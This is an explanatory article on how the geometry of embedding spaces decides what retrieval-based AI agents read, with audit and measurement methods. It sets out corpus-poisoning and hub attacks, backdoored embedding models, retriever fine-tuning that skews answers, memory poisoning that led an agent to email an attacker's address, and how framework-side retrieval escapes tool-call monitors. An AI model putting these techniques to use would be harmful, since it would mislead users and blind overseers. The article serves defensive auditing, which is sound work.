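# How the geometry of embedding spaces can steer AI agents, and how to audit for it

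## How agents use embeddings to choose what they read

An AI agent is a language model connected to code that lets it take actions, such as searching a collection or calling a tool, and continue based on the results. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, while the agent may have access to millions of documents and thousands of tools. Many agents choose which few to show the model by comparing vectors.

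An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a text, an image or the description of a tool. A neural network called an embedding model produces these vectors, and it should give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The geometry of an embedding space is the arrangement of its vectors, including where they crowd together, where there are hardly any, and which ones lie close to a great many others. Because an agent reads the items whose vectors lie near its query's vector, this arrangement affects what the agent does, whether or not anyone intended it to.

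### From a request to the model's context

Suppose a customer tells a shop's support agent that her parcel arrived broken and she wants her money back. The shop has already split its policy documents into chunks, used the embedding model to turn each chunk into a vector, and stored the vectors with their texts in an index. A chunk is typically 100 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and an embedding typically has a few hundred to about 3,000 numbers (Lopez Fune, 2026, *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*). The same embedding model turns the customer's complaint into a vector. A search then finds the k stored vectors most similar to it, and their texts, called the top-k, go into the language model's context. The embedding model and the search together make up the retriever.

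*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the system may rewrite a customer's request before embedding it, split it into sub-questions, or draft a hypothetical answer and search with that. Each version has its own vector and neighbours, so reproducing a retrieval requires the exact query the agent sent.

Two measures of similarity are in common use. For a query *q* and a stored item *d*, each a list of *m* numbers, they are

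$$q \cdot d = \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i d_i \qquad\text{(dot product)}$$

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|} \qquad\text{(cosine similarity)}$$

where the length ‖*q*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by both lengths, so a long vector can score highly without pointing in quite the right direction. With the query at (4, 3), which has length 5, and three stored items:

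| Stored item | Vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | (3, 4) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| General terms of sale | (12, 0) | 12 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Opening hours | (0, 5) | 5 | 15 | 0.60 |

If k is 1, cosine similarity returns the refund policy, while the dot product returns the general terms of sale, which rank first only because their vector is longer. Feng and Watanabe (2026) prove in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* that only the length of a stored item's vector can reorder a ranking in this way. Doubling the query to (8, 6), for example, doubles all three dot products, so their order stays the same.

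Retrievers use different measures. Feng and Watanabe list DPR, an early and much-copied retriever, among those that use the dot product, and the BGE family among those that use cosine. Many systems scale every vector to length 1, which makes the two measures equal. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) does this with the 1,024-number embeddings of a model called BGE-M3. But a vector's length can carry useful information. When Feng and Watanabe trained a retriever that ignored the query's length but kept the document's, its score on a set of reasoning-heavy searches rose from 7.4 to 12.7 out of 100. An auditor should find out early which measure an index uses, because under the dot product an item can rank higher by having a longer vector, as well as by pointing in a direction closer to the query's.

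### Documents, memories and tools

The support agent may run the same search over other collections, such as notes from earlier conversations with this customer. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the vector database the dominant form of memory kept outside the model. To use it, the agent embeds the new query, fetches the nearest memories and appends them to the prompt.

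Agents often choose tools the same way. Tool libraries have grown from dozens of hand-written functions to thousands of real services, according to *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026), and their descriptions no longer fit comfortably into a prompt. In *ToolLibGen* (2025), the language model writes a short query describing the function it needs, the retriever compares that query with embeddings of each tool's name and description, and the model chooses from the nearest few. *Tool-to-Agent Retrieval* (2025) embeds whole agents in the same vector space as individual tools, so one search can route a request to either. A misplaced document may lead to a wrong sentence in an answer, but a misplaced tool description can limit which actions are available to the agent. For example, if the refund tool is not in the top-k results, the language model may never receive the option to issue a refund.

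Agents also read some items that vector search did not retrieve. Huang and colleagues describe memories kept as plain text summaries or as rows in a database, and van Duijn and colleagues recommend running keyword search alongside vector search. The geometry of the embeddings cannot explain why an agent read an item that it got in one of these other ways.

### How training places the texts

Nobody assigns the vectors by hand. An embedding model usually learns them by contrastive training, in which each example consists of a query, a text that matches it and several that do not. The training adjusts the network so that the query's similarity to its match rises relative to the others. The loss that the HONOR Agentic Search Team (2026) use for tools in *MagicSelector* is the standard one:

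$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,t^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,t^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(q,t_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity, *t*⁺ is the matching tool, each *t*⁻ is a wrong tool, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences in similarity. If τ is 0.05, the match scores 0.80 and a single wrong tool scores 0.60, the loss is 0.02 and the network learns almost nothing from the example. If the wrong tool scores 0.78 instead, the loss is 0.51. The network learns most from wrong tools that score close to the match, so the HONOR team collects the wrong tools that its own model scored highly and trains on them again.

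The training loss compares a query only with the texts in its own training example. It doesn't account for how often a text will be retrieved across all the queries a future index receives, or for which parts of the embedding space that index will leave empty. A model can therefore do well at its training task and still arrange the documents in that index poorly.

### What approximate search and a reranker add

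Comparing a query with several million vectors takes time, so large systems search approximately. One common method links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. Another sorts the vectors into groups and searches only the nearest groups. Both occasionally miss an item that an exact search would find.

A reranker then reorders the candidates. The retriever embeds the query and the item separately, but a typical reranker is a cross-encoder, which processes the two together and can distinguish a tool that cancels an order from one that only looks it up. Cross-encoding is too slow for a whole library but feasible for a shortlist. In the sketch by van Duijn and colleagues, the search returns 200 candidates, and 8 go to the language model after reranking.

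A reranker cannot promote an item that is not on the shortlist. In *The Crowded Embedding Space*, Ashrafi and Roth (2026) tested how much this matters using posts from 20 internet newsgroups, with Macintosh hardware as a minority topic among posts from the other 19. With a short shortlist, even a perfect reranker failed because the right posts were missing. Longer shortlists helped the perfect reranker, but beyond about 100 candidates a real cross-encoder stopped improving or got worse because there were so many plausible wrong answers. Ashrafi and Roth also argue that link-following search worsens the problem because its paths drift towards dense clusters and stop there. That is plausible, but their crowding experiments used exact search, so they did not test this.

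### Anisotropy, hubs and sparse regions

Anisotropy is the uneven use of directions in an embedding space. It can come from a component that all the vectors share. Suppose two texts have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are at right angles and have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (0, 0, 2) to both raises the similarity to 0.8, although the texts are the same. Lopez Fune shows that the cosines of unrelated random vectors of *m* numbers with no shared component scatter around 0 by roughly 1/√*m*, or about 0.04 when *m* is 768. Anisotropy can also come from unequal spread. If the first coordinate of every item ranges from −10 to 10 and the second only from −0.1 to 0.1, the second has almost no influence on any ranking.

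A hub is a stored item that appears in the top-k results of far more queries than is typical. *HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test with 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries at k = 10. The queries had 69,800 result slots in total, so filling them at random would have left out about half the passages. With one method of computing the embeddings, 97.45% of the passages never appeared, and the remaining 2,550 filled an average of 27 slots each.

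A sparse region is a part of the space that holds few or no stored items. The middle of a collection is often sparse. Suppose the earlier example had four stored items, at (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 2) and (0, −1, 2). Their average, or centroid, is (0, 0, 2), where no item lies. Any two of the four have a similarity of 0.8 or 0.6, but each has a similarity of 0.89 to the centroid. If an item were added at the centroid, it would rank second for a query identical to any of the four, behind the exact match, so a search with k = 2 would return it every time. An item added to the empty middle of a crowded collection can therefore become a hub.

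In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that almost none of the embeddings in a question-answering collection were close to their centroid. When they divided the collection into clusters, the middle of each cluster was nearly empty as well. Sparse regions outside these centres matter too. A plain top-k search returns the k items nearest to a query even if they are all far away and match it poorly, so an item placed near such a query would have little competition.

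### Three sources of influence

An odd retrieval can come from geometry that nobody intended, from items that someone planted in the index, or from an altered embedding model.

Documents on a niche topic can become hard to retrieve because a popular neighbouring topic has grown, even if nobody intended it. Ashrafi and Roth model a query with one correct document and estimate the chance that no other document lies closer. If *n* is the number of closer documents expected from the local density, that chance is about e^(−n), which is 37% when *n* is 1 and 5% when *n* is 3. They tested this on pairs of questions that people had marked as duplicates. The retriever ranked the duplicate first almost every time when the index held few other questions, but for fewer than 60% of queries when it held about 200,000. In a test on film noir plots, the success rate was below 20% once about 2,000 ordinary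 crime, action and thriller plots were present. This is weaker evidence than the duplicate questions, because a noir plot counted as a success only if its nearest neighbour was also labelled noir, and a similar crime story may be a reasonable neighbour.

Attackers can exploit the same geometry by planting items in the collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 papers on attacks against systems that feed retrieved material to a language model. In 42 of them, the attack works mainly by adding something to the stored collection. Vectors planted in the empty centres that Li, Zhou and colleagues describe affected up to 94.4% of queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) cites a study of image search in which one planted hub ranked first for 84% of the test queries. Hubs also occur naturally, so appearing in the results for many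 queries does not by itself prove that an item was planted.

Someone who tampers with an embedding model's training can make a rare word or pattern shift the vector of any text that contains it towards a chosen point, while other texts are embedded normally. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) distinguishes this attack from one that leaves the model unchanged and plants documents that are retrieved only when a query contains a certain trigger. The two may look the same in a retrieval log, with a strange item appearing whenever a particular word does. Embedding the same queries and documents again with a trusted copy of the model, if one exists, helps to tell them apart. If the strange item still appears, the problem is more likely to be in the index than in the model.

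### Position and content

An item's vector, which is its position in the embedding space, determines whether the agent reads its content. In a vector database, the vector and the content are separate pieces of data. The search uses only the vectors and returns identifiers, and the system then fetches the matching records, so the search doesn't check that a vector belongs to its text.

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) tested whether a passage's position in embedding space could get it retrieved regardless of what it said. They planted a single passage among about 2.7 million from Wikipedia and counted the test queries for which it ranked in the top 20. With an embedding model called Contriever, it did so for about 80% of queries. With another, DPR, it did so for none, even though the attack had targeted DPR specifically.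 Both are older models, and the attack did worse against the more advanced ones in the study, so the 80% figure should not be applied to current systems. The difference between the two models is more useful, because it shows that a collection's vulnerability to the same attack can depend heavily on the embedding model.

A useless item whose vector places it in the top-k does harm even if its content isn't persuasive, because it displaces a useful item. To steer an answer in a chosen direction, a text must be both retrieved and persuasive. Xu and colleagues describe the passages in PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack, as both retrievable and able to direct the answer. The language model may still disregard what it reads, and ToolLibGen instructs its model not to rely too much on the retrieved tools. A harmful text whose vector lies far from every query can sit in the index for years without a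 vector search retrieving it.

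## Tracing what retrieval can change and what monitors record

An audit of an agent's embeddings starts with an inventory. The auditor lists every point at which a similarity search selects something for the agent, then finds out who can write to the index behind it and what the system logs there. For the shop's support agent, the inventory might look like this:

| What the search selects | Who can write to the index | What the shop logs |
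|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | The policy team, and a script that imports suppliers' web pages | The final answer only |
| Notes from earlier conversations | The agent, which summarises what customers type | Each call to the memory-search tool |
| Tools | The shop's engineers and outside tool providers | The tool the agent called, without the shortlist |

People with no account on the system may still be able to write to an index. If the agent saves notes from its conversations, a customer can add text to its memory by typing it into the chat. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) lists Wikipedia, Reddit comments and ordinary web pages among the sources outsiders can use to add text to a collection.

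### A log record for one search

A useful log record holds enough to run a search again and get the same result. Suppose the agent rewrites the customer's complaint about her broken parcel as a short query, and the system passes three documents to the language model. The record could contain:

| Field | Example | What the auditor can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "item damaged in delivery, customer wants money back" | The vector used in the search, and whether rewriting changed the request |
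| Index version | Policies, 30 November 2026, 14:00 | Which documents were competing at that moment |
| Embedding model version | Name, release and checksum | The vectors of the query and the documents |
| Candidates and scores | Replacements 0.83, Repairs 0.81, Store credit 0.80, Refunds 0.78 | How close each document came to selection |
| Ranks | 1, 2, 3, 4, both before and after reranking | Whether the vector search or the reranker set the order |
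| Items passed on | Replacements, Repairs, Store credit | What the language model could read |

The list of candidates should include documents that narrowly missed selection. Here the refund policy missed third place by 0.02, and a log of only the items passed on would omit it. The two version fields are just as important, because without them the auditor can only repeat the query against today's index with today's embedding model, and can't tell whether a different result comes from a new document, a deleted one or a change of model. The record should also include k, the similarity measure and the settings of any approximate search.

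Standard logging tools cover part of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, define a retrieval record with fields for the collection and the model's name. Developers have to switch on the fields for the query text and the returned documents, with their identifiers and scores, and the query text field carries a warning that it may contain sensitive information. Teams have to add their own fields for the index version and the items that reached the language model. According to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page, the conventions are still in development and have moved to their own repository, so the details may change.

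### Changing the documents while the language model stays fixed

Several experiments have kept the language model the same and changed only what it receives from the retriever. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, did this by altering the embedding model. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a language model retrieved text to answer from.) They used two sets of questions with more than one acceptable answer. One set asks for a famous person, such as an athlete who broke several records, and either a man or a woman would be correct. The other asks the model to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement about a disputed policy. They scored the answers to each set from −1 (all men or all liberal) to 1 (all women or all conservative), and scored the retrieved documents the same way, with one document per question.

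They started with GTE-base, a small embedding model of 109 million parameters, and fine-tuned 120 versions of it to favour documents about women or documents with conservative views. Light fine-tuning, which changed only the last few layers or blended the retrained model with the original, was enough to reverse the model's preference. On the gender questions, the score of the retrieved documents rose from −0.52 to as high as 1.00 in validation. Kim and colleagues then connected 20 versions for each set of questions to six language models: Llama 3.1 in three sizes, Gemma 2 in two, and Mistral 7B. The answers shifted roughly in a straight line with the documents:

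$$R = s\,E + L + \varepsilon$$

*R* is the score of the answers, *E* the score of the retrieved documents, *L* the language model's score without retrieval, and ε what the other terms miss. The sensitivity *s* is 0 if the documents make no difference and 1 if the answers shift as much as the documents do. All six language models were sensitive on the gender questions, but their sensitivity varied widely on the political ones. The political documents retrieved with the original embedding model scored −0.43. The last column below gives a rough estimate of *s*, the slope of a line through the answer score at that point and the point where the answers balanced.

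| Language model | Answers without retrieval | Answers with the original embedding model | Document score at which answers balanced | Approximate *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 |

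The largest Llama model followed its documents almost completely, while Gemma hardly responded to them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one language model holds for another, even when both use the same embedding model and index.

Ordinary quality tests may also miss such a shift. On BEIR, a common collection of search tests, the original embedding model scored 0.526 for the relevance of its first result. The versions that balanced the answers scored between 0.481 and 0.528. Some of these versions therefore searched about as well as the original, even though they changed which views the language model read.

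Most agents read more than one document at a time. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, estimated how much the document at each rank contributes. They left the embedding model alone and sorted the documents into two groups, such as liberal and conservative. At each rank, a program picked a document from one group with probability *m* and from the other with probability 1 − *m*, which gives that rank an average score of 2*m* − 1. After running many combinations, they fitted

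$$R = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + L + \varepsilon$$

where *E*ₚ is the score of the documents at rank *p* and *w*ₚ is the weight of that rank. If the first rank had a weight of 0.3, for example, moving its documents from −0.5 to 0.5 would raise the score of the answers by 0.3. Zhao and colleagues found that each rank matters less as k grows. Some ranks even had negative weights, so that documents favouring one side there pushed the answers slightly towards the other.

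The equation predicted the results of combinations it had not been fitted to in 17 of 24 settings, across four language models and both kinds of bias. That is good enough to decide which ranks to examine first, but the seven failures are a reason to measure the effect in the system being audited. The equation also assumes that the documents' effects add up, which is doubtful when two documents repeat or contradict each other. Because a refusal counts as 0, a system that refused every question would appear perfectly balanced.

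Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a planted message in a real chat application, OpenWebUI. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books as its collection, added ten passages with a hostile description of Harry Potter, and asked 20 questions about how the books present him. As plain text, the message reached the top three results for one of the questions (5%). They then used versions of the passages whose vectors lay close to the average of many queries about Harry Potter. These reached the top three for 65% of the questions, and the share of answers with a negative view of him rose from 0% to 35%.

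The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the answers each time. The optimised passages contained extra text besides the message, so the content was not strictly identical, and the test was small, with 20 questions about one character. Still, the passages worked even though Ben-Tov and Sharif had prepared them with different queries and the application had split the books into new chunks. A larger test of search alone gave a similar result. Among about 8 million passages, ten plain advertisements for an invented phone brand never reached the top ten for questions about buying a phone, while ten optimised ones did for 76% of the questions.

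### When every retrieved document is true

A harmful selection doesn't need a hostile document. All four documents in the sample log record are accurate. Suppose the shop had updated its embedding model a week earlier, and the auditor runs the same query with both versions:

| Document | Score before the update | Rank | Score after the update | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 0.82 | 1 | 0.78 | 4 |
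| Replacements | 0.80 | 2 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Repairs | 0.77 | 3 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Store credit | 0.74 | 4 | 0.80 | 3 |

With k at 3, the language model now receives text about replacements, repairs and store credit. It offers the customer those three options, and she accepts a replacement without learning that she could have had a refund.

A monitor that checks the text would find no false statements or hidden instructions. The model's written reasoning would also look sensible, because the model compares only the options in its context. The only tool call creates a replacement order, which the agent has permission to do. Each of these checks could work perfectly and still miss the problem, because the evidence is in the document that ranked fourth, which the model never received.

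One such case could be an accident of wording, so the auditor would run perhaps 200 past complaints through both embedding models and count how often the refund policy reaches the top three. A fall from 170 complaints to 40 would show a systematic change, though not that anyone intended it. If the embedding model had stayed the same, the auditor would compare versions of the index instead, since several accurate new pages about replacements could also push the refund policy out of the top three. The questions that Kim and colleagues used were similar, in that each answer could pass a fact-check and the skew appeared only across many answers. To find out whether the missing policy would have changed what the agent did for this customer, the auditor would need to replay the case with the policy restored.

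### Retrieval that leaves no tool call

Many monitors read only the log of the agent's tool calls. If the language model searches memory by calling a tool, that call appears in the log. But the framework, the software that runs the agent, often does the search itself and inserts the results into the prompt, so there is no tool call to record. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, calls this difference retrieval observability.

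Leong ran tests with planted records of past tasks that contained an attacker's email address. An attack succeeded if the agent, running on GPT-4.1, imitated the record and drafted or sent an email to an outside address. When the agent had to fetch the record with a tool, the log of all 80 successful attacks contained a call that returned the address before the email. When the framework inserted the record, the log contained such a call in none of the 141 successful attacks.

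Leong acknowledges that the contrast is partly built into the design, because a search by the framework cannot produce a tool call by the agent. The agent could have left a trace by saving the address to its memory and looking it up again, but it never did so in those 141 cases. Only the agents with the tool-based version were reminded to use memory search, which departed from the study's published plan. The reminder makes the 80 out of 80 less surprising, but it can't explain the zero out of 141.

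The 141 cases are also far from independent. Leong planned 36 scenarios but later discovered that one factor had no effect on the planted text, which left 12 distinct scenarios. Only nine of those produced successful attacks with framework-side retrieval, one short of the minimum Leong had set in advance. Treating all 141 cases as independent would put the highest plausible rate of logged retrievals at about 3%, but treating each scenario as one observation raises it to about 30%. Leong therefore describes the result as directional.

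A logged retrieval is also weak evidence of an attack. Leong ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 language models and flagged every session in which the agent looked something up before sending an email. This rule flagged 24.7% of sessions when looking things up was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks and the rule catches 98 of them. Even at the lower rate, it would also flag about 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless sessions, so fewer than 4% of the flagged sessions would be attacks. When the rule also required an outside recipient, it still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails to outsiders.

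Leong has withdrawn several claims from earlier versions of the paper, including the advice to use the rule as a first filter and an evaluation on newer models whose figures Leong could no longer reproduce. Leong also withdrew every claim that the data ruled out an exception rate above 10%, and the claim that agents stop consulting memory once the information is in their prompt. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the planted rule was always in the prompt, but the agent still retrieved it from memory in all 108 trials where memory held a copy, and in none of the 108 where it did not. Leong now makes the narrower claim that a log of the agent's tool calls can't show where text inserted by the framework came from.

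The framework can log its own searches, as Leong agrees. OpenTelemetry already separates retrieval from tool execution, and *Semantic Conventions*, another specification for logging applications built on language models, also has a record type for retrieval steps. Searches therefore go unrecorded because of how the logging is designed, and a team can fix this without changing the agent. The team may also need to turn on optional fields, because without them the retrieval records show that a search took place but not what it returned.

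Writes to memory are worth logging for the same reason. In another of Leong's experiments, 28 successful attacks left no record of a retrieval call, but in 24 of them the agent had saved something to memory before sending the email. A repeat of the experiment with more detailed logs showed this pattern in 37 successful attacks, and the saved text was the attacker's in all of them. The same sequence of calls also appeared in 22 of 33 harmless sessions, so the log needs to include the saved text as well as the call.

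Even a complete log can't show whether the language model acted on the retrieved text. With framework-side retrieval, the planted record reached the prompt in every trial and usually ranked first. Yet the attack succeeded in 60 of 60 trials when the task was to follow up on a meeting, and in 0 of 60 when the task was to write a compliance report.

### Shortlists of tools

Ordinary logs record only the tool the agent called. To find out why the support agent didn't issue a refund, the auditor also needs the search's ranked shortlist of tools, with scores. If the refund tool is missing from the shortlist, the retriever excluded it; otherwise, the language model didn't choose it.

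Testing the agent on requests whose correct tool is known can show how many errors come from each step. Suppose the retriever shortlists the right tool for 80% of requests, and the language model chooses it in 90% of those cases. The agent then picks the right tool 72% of the time. The retriever accounts for 20 of the 28 percentage points lost, and a better language model could recover at most the other 8.

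In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how seven language models choose a tool once they have a list. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests for each group. They ran each request five times, rotating the tools so that each came first once. The models often favoured particular positions, especially early ones. Spreading the choices evenly over the five positions would mean moving 17% of them for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Of the features they examined, the similarity between the request and a tool's description best predicted which tool a model chose.

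Because the lists were fixed in advance, these experiments don't measure embedding-based shortlisting itself. They do suggest that a tool's rank within the shortlist could matter. If the system lists tools in order of similarity, a small shift in the vectors could move one to the top, where many models are more likely to pick it. A tool's description determines its vector, and the language model then reads the same description, so an outside provider who rewrites it can influence both retrieval and selection. Blankenstein and colleagues cite an attack that targeted both together and had a high success rate.

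### Incidents in deployed systems

Harmful text can reach a deployed system without any unusual geometry. Ben-Tov and Sharif link to sources for two well-known cases. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, repeating an old Reddit joke. The joke was about that problem, so its ordinary meaning is enough to explain why a search would find it. In 2023, the computer scientist Mark Riedl hid a line on a personal web page asking Bing's chatbot to mention that Riedl was a time travel expert, and the chatbot did so. This was ordinary prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that a model reads. One would expect a search for Riedl to return Riedl's own page.

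An incident depends on geometry if the text reached the model because of where its vector lay, and a plain version of the same message would not have reached it. Ben-Tov and Sharif could establish this in their chat test because they ran both versions. Someone investigating a real incident can make the same comparison by embedding a plain version of the message and checking where it would have ranked for the original query. They need the query, the scores of the competing documents, and the versions of the index and embedding model that were in use. A public account that gives only the harmful text and the resulting answer isn't enough to tell whether geometry played a part.

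## Measuring how far embeddings crowd into one direction

Once auditors have the right versions of the index and the embedding model, they can measure the vectors. Anisotropy is a good place to start because measuring it takes only a sample of vectors and a few lines of code. The two kinds of anisotropy, a strong shared direction and an uneven spread, need separate measurements because a model can have one without much of the other.

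### A shared direction

Suppose the auditor scales *n* vectors to length 1, labels them *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and averages them to get their centroid *c*. Taking the dot product of the centroid with itself gives

$$\|c\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_i\cdot x_j$$

For unit vectors these dot products are cosines, so the squared length of the centroid is the average cosine over all *n*² ordered pairs. The centroid's length is near 0 when the vectors point evenly in all directions, because they cancel out, and close to 1 when they crowd together.

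The sum includes *n* pairs in which a vector meets itself, each with a cosine of 1. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive the relation without them, which makes the average cosine between different vectors

$$S = \frac{n\|c\|^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

With 10,000 vectors, the two averages differ by at most 0.0001, but in a small set the difference matters. When the four items from the earlier example, (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 2) and (0, −1, 2), are scaled to length 1, their centroid has a squared length of 0.8. Four of the six pairs have a cosine of 0.8 and two have 0.6, so the average is 0.73, which matches the corrected formula.

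The items' average cosine with the centroid is ‖*c*‖, which is larger than ‖*c*‖² when ‖*c*‖ is between 0 and 1. This is why the centroid in that example was closer to the items than they were to one another.

### Uneven spread

To measure the spread, the auditor subtracts the centroid from every vector and computes the covariance matrix of the results. Its eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₘ, are the variances along *m* perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of greatest variance. The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue:

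$$r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_m}{\lambda_1}$$

The effective rank equals *m* if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the variance is in one direction. Eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2. Other definitions of effective rank exist, so an audit should state which formula it uses. For unit vectors, the total variance is 1 − ‖*c*‖². A strong shared direction therefore leaves less variance, but it doesn't determine how evenly that variance is spread across directions.

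Published studies more often report a measure called IsoScore, which runs from 0 to 1. *IsoScore* (2021) explains it as roughly the fraction of dimensions that a set of vectors uses evenly. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured both kinds of anisotropy in 19 models, including these five:

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest single coordinate | IsoScore |
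|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.002 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% | 0.118 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% | 0.008 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% | 0.124 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% | 0.370 |

GPT-2, a language model that wasn't trained for search, is extreme on every measure. One coordinate holds 0.411 of its total variance, and the largest eigenvalue is at least as big as any coordinate's variance, so GPT-2's effective rank can't exceed 1/0.411, or about 2.4, out of a possible 768. A stronger shared direction doesn't always come with a more uneven spread. E5-large has a much stronger shared direction than E5-Mistral, but its spread is more even.

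### What a shared direction does to a ranking

An idealised space with 768 dimensions shows why a shared direction could matter to an auditor. Let every unit vector have a component *a* along one shared direction *u*, and let the rest of it point in a random direction *r* at right angles to *u*. The cosine of two such vectors is

$$\cos(x,y) = a^2 + (1-a^2)\, r_x\cdot r_y$$

The last dot product averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a typical pair has a cosine of *a*². A vector lying exactly on the shared direction has a cosine of *a* with every embedding.

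| *a* | Typical cosine (*a*²) | Standard deviation | Cosine with a vector on *u* | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.033 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.023 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 10.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.007 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 13.1 |

The gap is 0.09 at both *a* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.9, but at 0.9 the other cosines are bunched so tightly that this gap puts the vector far ahead of them. In an index of a million items, about 6,000 would outrank the vector for a typical query at *a* = 0.1, but at *a* = 0.3 almost none ever would. The last column equals 27.7 × *a*/(1 + *a*), so it levels off below 14, and a moderately crowded space already gives the vector most of the advantage.

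Changing *a* from 0.1 to 0.9 brings the ordinary items' scores closer together but doesn't change their order, because their cosines all follow the same formula. A standard test of search quality would therefore give the same result in both spaces, even though an item on the shared direction would occasionally appear in the wrong results in the first space and would be a hub in the second.

This result is weaker on real data, because documents cluster by topic and the part of a vector outside the shared direction is far from random. If the documents and queries on one topic also have a component *t* along a direction of their own, two of them have a typical cosine of *a*² + *t*². This exceeds *a*, the query's cosine with the vector on the shared direction, when *t*² is greater than *a*(1 − *a*). The topic must then account for more than 23% of the remaining squared length when *a* is 0.3,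 or 47% when *a* is 0.9. A customer's query about refunds could therefore still retrieve refund documents first, provided the index holds at least k of them. The 6 and 13 standard deviations apply only to competition with unrelated documents. However, a vector at the centre of a topic's cluster has the same kind of advantage over the documents on that topic.

### Taking the measurements

For the shop's support agent, the procedure could be:

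1. Draw a random sample of stored items, and a separate sample of the queries the agent really sent, after any rewriting.
2. If the index uses the dot product, record the vectors' lengths before scaling them.
3. Scale every vector to length 1 and compute one centroid for the items and another for the queries. Report the squared length of each, and their dot product, which is the average cosine between a query and an item.
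4. Subtract each centroid from its own sample and compute the two effective ranks.
5. Repeat with fresh samples to see how much the figures vary, and file them with the versions of the index and the embedding model.

A modest sample is enough to estimate the average cosine. If the cosines of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 1,000 random pairs give an estimate accurate to within about 0.006. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs for the average cosine and 5,000 vectors for IsoScore. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) uses 100,000 of each.

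Measuring the spread takes more data. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) used 10,000 texts in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* and note that IsoScore is stable once the sample has more vectors than the embedding has dimensions. With fewer vectors, some directions have no variance only because the sample is too small. Effective rank is harder to estimate because chance inflates the largest eigenvalue in a sample. For a perfectly even space with 768 dimensions, random-matrix theory predicts an estimate of about 470 from 10,000 vectors and 650 from 100,000. The error is much smaller when one direction dominates the space, but an auditor should still compare only samples of equal size.

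Queries and stored items need separate measurements because many embedding models process them differently, for example by adding an instruction to the query. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same Wikipedia texts as queries and as passages. With E5-Mistral, the IsoScore was 0.076 for queries and 0.033 for passages. With gte-Qwen2, the two scores were almost equal.

In the idealised space, such a difference could change the conclusion. If the items have a component of 0.9 along the shared direction but the queries have only 0.3, a vector on that direction is 2 standard deviations ahead of a typical item. Measuring only the items would have given an estimate of 13.

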